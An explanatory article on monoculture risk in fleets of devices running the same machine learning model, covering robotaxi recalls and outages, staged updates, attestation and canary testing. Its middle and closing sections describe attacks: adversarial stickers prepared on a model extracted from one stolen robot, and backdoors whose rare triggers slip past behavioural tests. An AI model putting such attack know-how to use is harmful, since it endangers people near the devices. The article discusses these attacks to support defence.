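# Monitoring and controlling the diversity of machine learning models across device fleets

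## What a model fleet is and why its copies fail together

A model fleet is a population of deployed devices, such as vehicles, robots, phones, cameras or sensors, whose machine learning models one operator can update. The operator decides which model runs on the devices and answers for the results. The models run on the devices rather than in a data centre, which engineers call edge AI. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge Threats, Defenses, and Open Research Challenges* (Oesch, Weber and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual reasons for this: a device can decide in real time, keep private data to itself, send less over the network and keep working offline.

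When all or nearly all the devices run the same model, or close relatives of one model, the fleet is a monoculture, and any flaw in the model is present throughout the fleet. There is little research on whole fleets, so most of the relevant evidence comes from neighbouring subjects: groups of models that vote inside one machine, conventional software, and language models. It is often unclear how well this evidence applies to fleets.

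A fictional operator has 1,000 robots that deliver parcels along city pavements. They all run the same perception model, a program that takes a camera image and labels what is in it (kerb, pedestrian, bicycle, clear path). The rest of each robot's software uses those labels to decide when to brake and how to steer.

### From one training run to 1,000 robots

A perception model of this kind is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose results depend on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training program sets the weights by feeding the network images with known labels, measuring the error, adjusting each weight slightly to reduce it, and repeating. Operators often start from a network that somebody else has trained on a large general collection of images and fine-tune it, which means they continue the training on a smaller collection of their own.

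The trained network is often too large or too slow for a robot's processor, so engineers compress it. They may store each weight in 8 bits instead of 32, delete weights that contribute little, or train a smaller network to imitate the larger one. They convert the result to the format that the robot's chip needs and package it with the code that crops and scales camera images, the runtime that executes the network, and the settings. Then they sign the package cryptographically and put it on a server. In what is called an over-the-air update, the robots download the package, check the signature and install it. Phones get their models in a similar way, since an app store distributes the same embedded model to every user of an app.

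All the work up to the signature happens once, and the signed file is then copied to all 1,000 robots. A gap in the training images, a rounding error from the compression or a mistake in the cropping code therefore reaches every robot. The signature check rejects tampered files, so every robot installs the same file, including any mistakes made before it was signed.

Operators have good reasons to run the same model on every robot. *Building Diverse Computer Systems* (Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley, 1997) lists consistent behavior, simpler debugging, and easier distribution and maintenance as advantages of identical computers. With a single model, the robot operator runs one validation campaign before a release. When one robot behaves oddly, engineers can reproduce the fault on a bench unit and send one patch to the whole fleet. The logs are also comparable, so engineers can count a rare error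 on three robots in three districts as three occurrences of the same fault. With five variants (models that do the same job but differ in weights, architecture or training), the operator has to pay for five validation campaigns, and each variant has operating data from only 200 robots.

### Hardware faults and shared flaws

Random hardware faults affect devices independently. Suppose each robot in a fleet of 1,000 has a 1% chance of a camera failure on any given day. About 10 robots would stop per day, with a standard deviation of about 3, and a day with 30 stopped robots would come less than once in ten thousand years. The operator can handle these failures with a few spares and a repair crew.

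Now suppose the cameras are perfect, but the model labels the glare of a low sun on wet paving as an obstacle, and this light covers the whole city on 1% of days. The average is still 10 stopped robots per day, but 99 days in 100 have none and the other has 1,000, so the standard deviation is about 100. Spares don't help, however many there are. This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause makes many devices fail at about the same time.

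The numbers are invented, and real cases fall somewhere between the two. Every copy has the flaw, but a copy fails only when it receives an input that triggers it, and robots on different streets receive different images. A shared flaw can therefore cause only occasional, unexplained stops for months. Weather, an update or an attacker can cause a fleet-wide failure by exposing every copy to the trigger at once.

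### Adversarial examples and transfer

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has deliberately altered slightly to make a model give a wrong output. If f is the model, x is an image whose correct label is y, and δ is the alteration, then x + δ is an adversarial example when f(x + δ) ≠ y. The attacker looks for the smallest δ that causes an error, so that people don't notice the change. *Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Yan and Tan, 2019) uses this definition and gives the example of paper stickers that make a classifier misread road signs. An attacker who has the model's weights can calculate how a small change to each pixel shifts the output, then make the changes that push it towards an error. An attacker without the weights has to probe the device from outside or practise on a substitute model.

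Practising on a substitute can work because an adversarial input built against one model often fools another. Two models trained for the same job on similar images tend to have similar boundaries between "pedestrian" and "clear path", so an image altered just enough to cross one model's boundary may cross the other's too. The transfer rate is the share of adversarial inputs built against one model that also fool a second. Song and colleagues measured it with small networks on handwritten digits, everyday objects and German road signs. They built the attacks against a base model with one standard method, and between 7% and 17% of them also fooled newly trained models.

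Identical copies of a model have no diversity to measure. If one copy mislabels an input, the others do too. This makes a cross-device attack attractive, because an attacker can buy or steal one robot, extract its model, prepare the attack and use it against all the others. Song and colleagues noted that a factory-made model typically goes out to every product and stays unchanged until the next software upgrade, which gives the attacker plenty of time.

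*Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested existing defences in this situation, using a small network. The defences gave some protection as long as the attacker knew nothing about the target's internals. Once the attacker had an identical copy of the model, including its defence, every defence failed except retraining the model with different hyperparameters, the settings an engineer fixes before training starts. Defences that add randomness fail because the attacker can run the stolen copy many times, estimate its average behaviour and attack that. Zhang and colleagues call retraining costly.

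If all 1,000 robots run the same model, an adversarial sticker that works on the stolen robot also works on any of the other 999 that encounters it under similar conditions. If each robot instead had its own retrained model, and the range that Song and colleagues found held for street scenes, the average sticker would fool roughly 70 to 170 of those 999. It is a large assumption that the range would hold for street scenes. Oesch and colleagues expect attacks on an extracted model to work against other models for the same task even when the architectures differ, and the range is not strong evidence against that expectation because it comes from small networks and a single attack method.

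### How the worry about monoculture arose

Engineers first wanted diversity as a protection against accidents. In the 1970s, Brian Randell proposed programs that check their own results and fall back on a differently written spare (Zhang, Mohammed et al., 2020, *Diversity-By-Design for Dependable and Secure Cyber-Physical Systems*). Algirdas Avizienis introduced N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program from one specification and the versions run side by side, so that comparing their results exposes a faulty one. The scheme relies on the teams making different mistakes, but experiments by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in the 1980s showed that separately written versions did not fail independently. There is no obvious reason to expect two models trained separately on similar data to do so.

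Forrest and colleagues applied the argument to deliberate attacks. Observers had noticed that the Morris worm, an early program that spread itself across the Internet, could infect only a few types of machine. Forrest and colleagues proposed making each computer's copy of a program slightly different through random changes that don't affect its behaviour. To demonstrate this, they altered a compiler to add between 8 and 64 bytes of random padding to larger blocks of working memory. The padding stopped a known attack on a Linux printing program because the attack depended on the exact distance between two places in memory.

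The trick does not carry over to models unchanged. It requires every machine to produce the same output for the same input, which works against attacks that exploit memory layout, but an adversarial example exploits the relation between input and output. Oesch and colleagues describe ways to reorder and rescale the neurons of certain networks so that each device stores different weights but computes the same function, and they note that this does not protect against adversarial examples. Useful variants have to compute different functions, at least on the inputs where they go wrong. Each variant can therefore make errors of its own and needs its own validation.

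*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), a report for an industry association on the security risk of Microsoft's dominance, brought the word "monoculture" to a wider public. The analogy is with a field of genetically identical potatoes that one blight can destroy. Schneier, who co-wrote the report, still held in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010) that uniformity is dangerous, but he found three weaknesses in the analysis. First, computers with the same operating system differ in their firewalls, patches and networks, and the virulent Storm worm reached only 1 to 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Second, running two systems takes more expertise and money than running one. Third, two varieties are little better than one, whereas South America has hundreds of varieties of potato. His first point is weaker for delivery robots than for office computers,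 since one operator's robots are likely to share their firmware, network and patch level as well as their model.

A 2007 workshop for the US Air Force had reached a more practical position on the Air Force's plan to put nearly identical software on all its desktop computers. In *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (2008), Fred Schneider reported the advice he drew up with Ken Birman. It separates attacks that exploit a badly configured machine from attacks that exploit an error in the software. A single configuration that experts have locked down protects against the first kind but makes the second worse, because every machine then has the same programming error. Schneider and Birman recommended going ahead with the uniform desktop and adding automatic, randomised differences underneath. They also remarked that nobody had a principled way to measure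 diversity or to weigh it against uniformity.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed mathematically that sharing an algorithm can reduce the total value of firms' hires even without an attack or sudden change. In their model, two firms hire one candidate each, in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can rank the candidates privately, with accuracy θ_H, or use a shared algorithm with accuracy θ_A, which gives both firms the same ranking. They prove that for any θ_H there is some higher θ_A at which each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, yet the two hires together would be worth more if both firms ranked privately.

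The proof needs two conditions. First, when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first name on either list must be worth more on average than the second name on that list. Second, a firm that hires second must do better when the firm before it used a less accurate ranking. Intuitively, a second firm using the shared algorithm must take the next name on a list whose errors already affected the first hire, while a firm with a private ranking assesses the remaining candidates independently. However, *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a tight bound on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. It leaves the question open for other models.

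Neither result transfers directly to robots, because firms compete for the same candidates, so one firm's choice changes who is left for the other, while robots labeling different street scenes don't compete. If one model is more accurate on those scenes than the alternatives, the fleet makes fewer errors on average when every robot runs it, but the errors happen together. The case for diversity in a fleet therefore depends on how much worse 1,000 simultaneous failures are than 1,000 scattered ones, or on attackers, who can make a rare error frequent.

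### Three things called diversity

Strictly speaking, fleet diversity means that different devices run different models. If 500 robots run variant A and 500 run variant B, an input that causes errors only in A can stop at most half of the robots.

Diversity can also mean that one device runs several models on the same image and combines their answers, usually by a vote. These models form an ensemble. An ensemble can make each robot harder to fool, but if all 1,000 robots carry the same one, the fleet is still a monoculture, and an image that causes a wrong vote on one robot will cause it on the rest.

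A fleet can also change its model over time, so that an attacker who has spent months on a stolen model may find that the robots no longer run it. But if the whole fleet switches on the same night, the robots still share one model at any moment, and a bad new version reaches all of them. Zhang and colleagues warn in their survey of cyber-physical systems that each reconfiguration adds overhead and that reconfiguring too often can degrade the system.

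The literature often mixes these arrangements. In Song and colleagues' design, each car makes several copies of its factory model by perturbing the weights, retrains them while its computer is idle, and later replaces them with new ones. The car runs the copies one after another on each image until the answer is clear enough, then takes the majority label. It treats strong disagreement as a sign of attack. The design combines all three kinds of diversity (between cars, within a car and over time), so its overall success does not show how much the differences between cars contribute.

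Much of the work on training models to have different weaknesses was also intended for ensembles. Oesch and colleagues consider it an open question whether those methods protect a fleet in which each device runs only one model. In an ensemble, the other models can outvote a weak one, but a device that runs only the weak model has nothing to correct its errors.

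## Identifying the causes that can stop many devices at once

Running different models on different devices protects a fleet against some common causes of failure but not others. Before paying for variants, the operator of the 1,000 delivery robots needs a list of what could stop many of them at once. The operator can make this list by following a single robot through a working day and writing down everything it shares with the others: the model, the code around the model, the update server, the maps, the mobile network, the people who answer its requests for help, and the password on its maintenance port. For each entry, the operator notes how many robots depend on it, what could make it fail for all of them on the same day, and whether a robot would then stop, pull over or keep operating incorrectly.

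For each entry, the operator then asks whether half of the robots would have kept working if that half had been running a differently trained model that day.

The entries fall into five classes:

- a flaw in the model, or in the driving software around it, that every copy has
- an attack that works on every copy
- an update that breaks devices that worked before
- a back-end (the servers that devices rely on while they operate) or a support team that the whole fleet depends on
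- cryptographic keys or firmware (the low-level software that starts a device and runs its hardware) that all devices share

Most of the public cases involve robotaxi companies, because they own large fleets, update every car themselves, and cannot easily hide a car that stops in traffic.

### Flaws that every copy has

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix, Arizona, was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that part of the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A driverless Waymo car hit the pickup. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions happened at low relative speed and injured nobody. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) explains that the company's software wrongly predicted where the pickup would go because it kept pointing in a different direction from the tow truck.

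Waymo installed a fix on all its cars between 20 December and 12 January, then filed a recall in February with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. A recall in this industry is often a formal notice about a software change that the company has already made. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (NHTSA, 2024) covers 444 vehicles and reports that all of them had the defect. Only the two cars that encountered the truck crashed.

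A different model might have kept the second car from colliding with the truck, but that is far from certain. Vehicles towed in this way are so rare that two models trained on the same driving records could easily both lack examples. It is also unclear from the recall notice whether a trained model or hand-written code made the bad prediction. An operator with a recording of such a scene can replay it through other models to see whether they predict it correctly. An alert from the first car to others nearby to keep clear of the truck might also have prevented the second collision, without any change of model.

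NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers the same kind of flaw in 3,871 Waymo vehicles, nearly nine times as many as the 2024 recall. These were all the cars with Waymo's fifth-generation driving system that could use freeways without a driver, which is nearly the whole fleet. One car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put operational measures in place, but on 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo decided on a recall on 8 June, began updating the cars on 16 June and finished by 29 June.

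The notice gives two explanations for the May events, which may both apply: the software did not recognise the roadworks, or it put too much weight on avoiding other dangers on the freeway. If the software did not recognise the roadworks, a variant with a different perception model might have done so. But if it recognised them and the car entered anyway to avoid something else, the problem is in the part of the software that chooses between hazards, and variants that share that part will all make the same choice.

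An earlier Waymo recall shows the second kind of fault more clearly. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a car on a faster road might slow but not stop "in response to detecting a potentially untraversable flooded lane". The car had already detected the water, so a better detector would not have fixed the fault. Similarly, the delivery robots could use five different perception models across the fleet and still all drive into a flooded underpass if they shared a rule to slow down and continue.

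In November 2026 Waymo filed two more recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. Each appears to cover the entire driverless fleet, including both fifth- and sixth-generation systems, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). One again concerned closed freeway lanes, with eight incidents counted by Waymo between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November Waymo issued an update meant to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, but three more cars drove into coned-off lanes a few days later, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). The other recall followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. The car had followed the officer's directions, but something then temporarily obstructed the officer. Waymo completed a fix for that problem on 6 November, before the filing, according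 to *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026). It was still working on a remedy for the closed lanes.

In the November recalls, two generations of driving system had the same defects. This is not clear evidence that diversity fails, because the two generations may share most of their software, and it is unclear how much their models differ.

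The freeway recalls of June and November give dates or counts for 24 entries into closed lanes or roadworks, and 15 of those happened on three days (five, seven and three cars). Presumably several cars passed the same roadworks. A rare flaw can therefore cause a cluster of failures without any attacker or update, because many copies of a model in one city encounter the same obstacle.

Nobody reported a collision or injury from the autumn incidents, but California's vehicle regulator barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and Waymo then stopped freeway trips across the United States. Waymo might have been able to argue for keeping some cars on the freeway if they ran a second variant that had been shown to handle roadworks well. But the California order applied to all the company's cars, whatever version they ran, so a second variant would have helped only if the regulator had accepted that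 argument.

### Attacks that work on every copy

The evidence for this class comes mainly from experiments, such as those by Zhang and colleagues with stolen copies. Using different models is most clearly valuable here, but the benefit depends on the transfer rate between the variants the operator actually runs.

The benefit of using different models also depends on whether the attack targets the model. In the summer of 2023, activists in San Francisco immobilised robotaxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. This worked on both Waymo's and Cruise's cars, although the companies had developed their software separately, because both designs stopped when something was on the car. That rule is sensible, but other people can exploit it. Variants may help against a sticker that makes a model classify a pedestrian as a clear path, but a bag over the camera will stop any robot that needs to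 see, whichever model it runs. The operator's list should therefore record which part of the robot each attack exploits.

### Updates that break working devices

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, a company whose security software runs on business computers, sent a faulty file to its customers' Windows machines. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers crashed. They were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but they included computers at airlines, hospitals and banks.

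CrowdStrike's root cause analysis, published the following month, traced the crash to a mismatch between the new file, whose rules used 21 input values, and the program on the computers, which supplied only 20. When the program tried to read the twenty-first value, it tried to access memory it was not allowed to read. Because the program ran inside the core of the operating system, the whole computer crashed. Earlier files had accepted any value in the twenty-first field, so the program had never had to read it and tests had not exposed the mismatch.

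CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Many machines crashed each time they started, before they could download the fix, so technicians had to repair them by hand, often one at a time.

Customers could already choose to run a slightly older version of the CrowdStrike program, which protected them from a bad new release of the program itself. But CrowdStrike treated the file with the mismatch as content rather than software, and it sent content to all customers at once. A model fleet can have the same gap. An operator may test new code on 20 robots first but send new weights, confidence thresholds or maps to all 1,000 overnight because they look like data, even though a wrong threshold can stop a robot just as a crash can.

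Diversity of operating systems limited the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024. Apple and Linux computers running the company's software kept working because the faulty file was only for Windows. Model variants would give similar protection against an update that replaced only one variant's weights, but not against an update that broke a runtime or settings file they all used. Staged release, in which a small group of devices receives the update first, limits the damage in both cases if the fault appears before the next group is updated.

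An update can also reach a whole fleet and fail without obvious signs, leaving every device with the fault the update was meant to fix. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether a Waymo update from late 2025 had failed to stop its cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. The inquiry covers nearly 3,000 cars, and Claims Journal reports that most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy.

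### Overloaded support in San Francisco

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco and put traffic lights out across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and occasionally ask a remote worker to confirm their choice before they move. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog. Cars waited for answers in streets that were already jammed. Tech Brew adds that the mobile network was also down. Waymo paused the service on Saturday evening and, as Fortune reported, resumed it on Sunday afternoon.

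Overloaded remote support caused the stoppage, and model diversity would not have prevented it. The cars had handled thousands of unlit traffic signals. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the stoppage looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars, because the company could not help so many cars at once.

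Such a queue can grow quickly in the case of the delivery robots. Suppose ten support workers each answer one request a minute, or 600 an hour in total, and the robots normally send 200 an hour. In the first half hour of a blackout, 800 robots reach a dark crossing and each asks for help once. The workers answer 300 requests, which leaves 500 robots standing at the kerb or in the road. The last in the queue will wait another 50 minutes.

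Giving half of the robots a different perception model does not shorten the queue unless the new model leads to fewer requests for help. If robots can safely make fewer requests, the operator might as well change the rule for all of them. Splitting the support team into two independent centres does not help either, because each centre would have five workers and half of the robots, and the same blackout would cause a 50-minute wait at both. The useful remedies are spare staff, fewer requests and an early decision to take robots off the street. Koopman thought that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began to have trouble. Waymo chose to give the whole fleet more information about power cuts, so that cars could cross dark intersections more decisively.

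The effects spread beyond Waymo's passengers. Gioino (2026), in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*, puts the San Francisco fleet at 800 to 1,000 cars and reports that they impeded emergency vehicles. At a hearing on 2 March 2026, Mary Ellen Carroll, who heads the city's emergency department, complained that police and other responders had to move robotaxis themselves. An operator should therefore count the emergency services among the resources its devices share, because if 500 robots need a person to move them, the people available may be the responders the city needs most.

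### The unexplained stoppage in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, many of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on roads in Wuhan, some in the middle lanes of ring roads. The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) reports that more than 100 of Baidu's 1,000-plus robotaxis in the city stopped. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), written 100 days later, puts the number at 80 to 100 and reports several rear-end collisions. Some passengers were stuck on elevated roads for up to two hours. Police reported no injuries.

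No official cause seems to have been published. The police gave "system malfunction" as a preliminary finding. On 2 April, an official at Wuhan's transport bureau said the authorities were investigating and would publish their findings. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported on 5 September that Apollo Go had still not disclosed what triggered the failure or how it had changed its system.

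Three unofficial accounts roughly agree. A customer-service worker told one stranded passenger that there was a network fault. An industry source quoted in the Chinese press thought a safety self-check had stopped the cars. 凤凰网科技 states, without naming a source, that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers and then followed a built-in rule to stop where they were. A lost connection followed by an automatic stop would fit all three, but this is still a guess.

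If the guess is right, using different models would not have helped, since all the cars would have lost the connection and followed the same rule. Two separate back-ends, each serving half of the cars, could have confined the failure to one half. It would also have helped if the cars could cope better without the connection. A final draft of a Chinese national standard, completed on 16 June, requires a self-driving system to operate safely with its own resources when communication is unstable or remote help fails. Similarly, a pavement robot is less of a hazard during a server outage if it can reach the pavement's edge on its own.

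These answers change if the real cause was a bad update or a flaw in a model. The size of the stoppage doesn't identify the cause. About one car in ten stopped, perhaps because the fault reached only part of the fleet, or because many of the other cars were parked that evening. The operator should keep the cause marked as unknown and plan for more than one explanation.

The authorities' response also affected companies whose cars had kept running. In April, Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that China had stopped issuing new permits for driverless vehicles (*China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, carried by The Star). The freeze kept companies from adding robotaxis, starting new tests or moving into new cities. Pony AI and WeRide, two of Baidu's rivals, said their existing services were operating normally. San Vicente (2026) reported on 23 July, in *La Chine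 autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*, that authorisations had resumed after several months.

Apollo Go's recovery in Wuhan took longer. Passengers could order cars again in some outer districts in August. In November local authorities said the company was testing on the roads of one development zone before a phased return to commercial service, according to 虎嗅网's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026). By then, a stoppage of one evening had disrupted the service for more than seven months, and operators should allow for such delays when they estimate the cost of a fleet-wide failure.

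### Shared keys and firmware

A robot uses cryptographic keys to prove its identity, protect its settings and check that an instruction comes from its owner. If the maker gives every robot the same key, anyone who extracts it from one robot has it for all of them.

Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, examined the software of a commercial humanoid robot and compared several units. They found that the maker had built the same fixed keys into every unit, and that one key also worked on several of the maker's other robots, including four-legged ones. A nearby attacker who combined this key with a second flaw could take full control of a robot. However, a summary table in the paper contradicts the detailed analysis by listing the robot as having no hard-coded secrets.

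Model diversity doesn't protect against an attacker who controls a robot's computer, because the attacker can switch the model off, replace it or ignore its output, whichever variant the robot runs. Giving each robot its own key prevents someone who steals one robot from using its key to access the others.

Some keys are harder to vary from robot to robot. The operator of the delivery robots signs its updates with one key, and anyone who steals it can send any file to all 1,000 robots. Firmware also belongs on the list, because robots with five different models may still start up from the same low-level code. A security certificate that expires on every robot at the same time would stop them all, whatever model they run, even without an attacker.

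### Which remedies limit which causes

The table applies to variants that differ only in their models and share the rest of the robot's software. "Independent back-ends" means separate servers and support teams for different parts of the fleet.

| Cause | Example | Would different models limit it? | Would staged release limit it? | Would independent back-ends limit it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in the model | Possibly the two Waymo cars that hit one towed pickup, December 2023 | Sometimes, if the other model handles the scene correctly | Only if the rare scene turns up while few devices have the model | No |
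| Flaw in a shared driving rule | Waymo cars that slowed but did not stop for flooded lanes, 2026 | No | Only if the rare scene turns up early | No |
| Attack on every copy | Adversarial sticker prepared on a stolen robot (experiments) | Yes, if the transfer rate is low | No | No |
| Bad update | CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Only if the update changes one variant and leaves the others alone | Yes, if the fault shows itself early | Only if each back-end releases updates separately |
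| Overloaded support team | Waymo in San Francisco, December 2025 | No | No | No, unless the split adds staff |
| Loss of a shared back-end | Apollo Go in Wuhan, March 2026 (suspected, no official cause) | No | Only if a change to the back-end caused the loss | Yes |
| Shared keys or firmware | Humanoid robots with the same built-in keys, 2025 | No | Only for faults in new firmware | Only for keys kept on the servers, if each back-end has its own |

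## Recording which model every device runs

To work out how many robots one flaw could stop, the operator has to know what each robot has loaded. The update server's log is not enough, because it lists only what the operator sent. Some of the 1,000 robots were switched off that night, some began the update and fell back to the old version, and somebody may have tampered with one or two. A trustworthy inventory therefore compares recent evidence from each robot itself with the robot's manifest, a signed record of the model and supporting software the operator has approved for it.

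The procedure has six steps:

1. The operator writes and signs a manifest for each build of the model.
2. The robot receives the manifest with the update and refuses any manifest older than the one it has.
3. Each time it starts, the robot measures the software it loads and sends a signed report.
4. A server compares the report with the manifest and enters the result in the inventory.
5. If the two match, the robot receives the key that decrypts its model.
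6. From time to time the operator sends the robot inputs with known answers and checks its replies.

Oesch and colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory proposed most of this in November 2026. Their paper presents it as a design and reports no trial on a fleet. The parts come from ordinary computer security, where their strengths and weaknesses are fairly well known.

### What a manifest contains

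In the Oak Ridge proposal, a manifest describes the model, the preprocessing, the runtime, the configuration of the accelerator (the chip that runs the network) and the allowed versions. An operator looking for shared flaws also needs to know the parent model, the training data version, the compression and the device class.

The manifest identifies each file by its cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from the file's contents. Changing one weight gives a different hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. Version names are less reliable, since two teams can give the same name to different files. A practitioner's blog about running models on phones, tianpan.co, recommends hashes for this reason. The operator should hash the compressed file, because the robot loads that one.

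Here is a fictional entry for one of the delivery robots.

| Field | Entry for robot 0417 | What the operator can find with it |
|---|---|---|
| Model hash | 9f3c…e21a (pavement-perception 4.2, 8-bit build) | Robots with exactly the same file |
| Parent model | 41d7…08bb (pavement-perception 4.2, 32-bit original) | Robots whose files come from the same trained network |
| Training data version | city-images, September 2026 | Models that share a gap or an error in the data |
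| Preprocessing | crop-and-scale 1.8, hash c5a0…77f2 | Robots that share a cropping mistake |
| Compression | Weights in 8 bits | Robots exposed to the same rounding errors |
| Runtime | edge-runtime 3.4.1 | Robots that a runtime bug would stop |
| Accelerator | Neural processor B, firmware 7.2 | Robots that share a chip or firmware fault |
| Allowed versions | 4.2, or 4.1 after a failed update | Robots running something out of date |
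| Device class | Second-generation robot, 8 GB of memory | Robots that should have this build |

Suppose 700 robots have this entry, and the other 300 are an older type with so little memory that they need a build with 4-bit weights. Both builds are called 4.2, so the operator finds one model if it counts names and two if it counts hashes, with 70% and 30% of the fleet. A rounding error in the 4-bit build can affect only the 300 older robots, but a gap in the training images affects all 1,000, and the operator needs the parent field to see that both builds share it. The parent's own record names the general-purpose network that the operator fine-tuned, so the operator can follow the chain back as far as suppliers have declared it.

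Signing the manifest does not stop an attacker from reinstalling an old version with a known weakness, because the operator's signature on the old version is still valid. Oesch and colleagues therefore call for updates with rollback protection. They cite a model for firmware-update manifests from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet and has a working group on such updates called SUIT. Rollback protection usually relies on a counter. Each new manifest has a higher number than the last, and the robot stores the highest number it has accepted and refuses anything lower. To go back to version 4.1, an operator has to issue a new manifest, with a higher number, that points to the old file.

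### How a robot proves what it has loaded

Attestation is evidence, rooted in a device's hardware, of which software the device has loaded. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, is the IETF's general architecture for attestation. It defines roles and messages but leaves the choice of hardware and protocol open. In one of its examples, which is close to the robot operator's situation, a manufacturer wants to protect a machine learning model on devices that its customers own.

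The evidence begins with measured boot, in which each piece of software measures the next one before starting it. Measuring a program means calculating its hash and storing the result where the program cannot alter it. In an example from Birkholz and colleagues, code in read-only memory measures the bootloader, which loads the operating system and measures its core. They add that the operating system could measure an application in the same way. The robot operator needs this extra step because a report that ends with the operating system contains nothing about the model. The measurements must also cover the weights, the cropping code and the settings.

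The robot signs the measurements with a key in its security hardware and sends them to a server called the verifier. To judge the report, the verifier needs an endorsement, typically from the hardware's maker, that the key belongs to a genuine device. It also needs reference values, which are the hashes it should expect. The operator can take these from its manifests. IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* includes a 2026 draft of a standard format for reference values. The report must also be new, or a compromised robot could resend an old one. To prevent this, the verifier commonly sends a random number that the robot must include in what it signs.

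The verifier passes its result to whichever system has to make a decision, in this case a key server. The robot stores the model encrypted, and the key server releases the decryption key only to a robot in an approved state. The server's log records which robots have been able to decrypt which model, but not which are still running it.

Each robot needs its own signing key, or a single captured robot could send reports that pass as coming from any of the others. Oesch and colleagues also say that no device in the field should be able to sign releases for the fleet.

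A robot may also contain several computers. Oesch and colleagues point out that measurements of its main processor give no information about a separate accelerator. For such composite devices, Birkholz and colleagues describe a lead component that collects evidence from the other components and sends it to the verifier with its own.

### What a matching report leaves open

An operator can skip the security hardware and have the robot's ordinary application report the model's hash. This catches accidental errors, such as an update that stopped halfway, and such errors may well be the most common problem. It does little to detect an attack, because malware that has replaced the model can send the approved hash instead of the real one.

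Even a trustworthy measurement shows only which model a device had in memory at that moment. A robot that measured the right model at six in the morning may have a different one in memory by noon, or an attacker may be altering the camera images before they reach the model. Frequent measurements shorten the time a changed model can go unnoticed but do not eliminate it.

The protected hardware can fail too. In attacks called CLKSCREW and Plundervolt, researchers broke two widely used protected environments, Arm's TrustZone and Intel's SGX, by manipulating the processor's power management to cause errors. Oesch and colleagues describe these attacks as historical results on specific products, and conclude that anyone who relies on such hardware to protect a captured device should state which physical attacks they have tested.

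Hash checks also conflict with reordering and rescaling neurons, because a robot that does this at every start changes its model's hash each time. The operator would instead have to approve the source model and the reordering program, and have some way to tell a legitimately reordered model from a replaced one. Oesch and colleagues treat this as an unsolved research problem.

Finally, an approved model can be harmful. A backdoor is behaviour that somebody has hidden in a model, often by tampering with its training, so that the model works normally until the input contains a particular trigger. If a backdoored model passes through the official release process, its hash will match the manifest, and attestation will correctly confirm that all 1,000 robots have it.

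### Checking behaviour with test inputs

Test inputs, which Oesch and colleagues call canaries, check what a model does rather than which file it came from. The operator might send each robot 50 labelled street images a night while it charges, and flag any robot that gives unexpected labels. The expected labels should come from a bench unit with the same build, since a 4-bit build may legitimately label a difficult image differently from an 8-bit one. These tests can also expose an accelerator that has loaded the right file but calculates wrongly. Oesch and colleagues consider behavioural testing the main way to detect a backdoor in an official release.

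A robot that makes no mistakes in a test on ordinary images may still have a backdoor. If a robot mislabels a share p of ordinary street images, the chance that it labels all n randomly chosen ones correctly is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.3% and n = 1,000, that chance is about 5%, so 1,000 correct answers are reasonable evidence that the robot mislabels less than 0.3% of images like those in the test. But a backdoor's trigger might be a yellow square beside a doorbell, which rarely appears in ordinary images. The backdoor then adds almost nothing to p until an attacker puts up yellow squares beside doorbells, after which the model fails wherever there is one.

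No one can test a model on every possible image. Even among grey images of 32 by 32 pixels with 256 levels of brightness, there are 256¹⁰²⁴ possibilities, a number with more than 2,400 digits. Testing can therefore find a trigger only if one of the test images happens to contain it.

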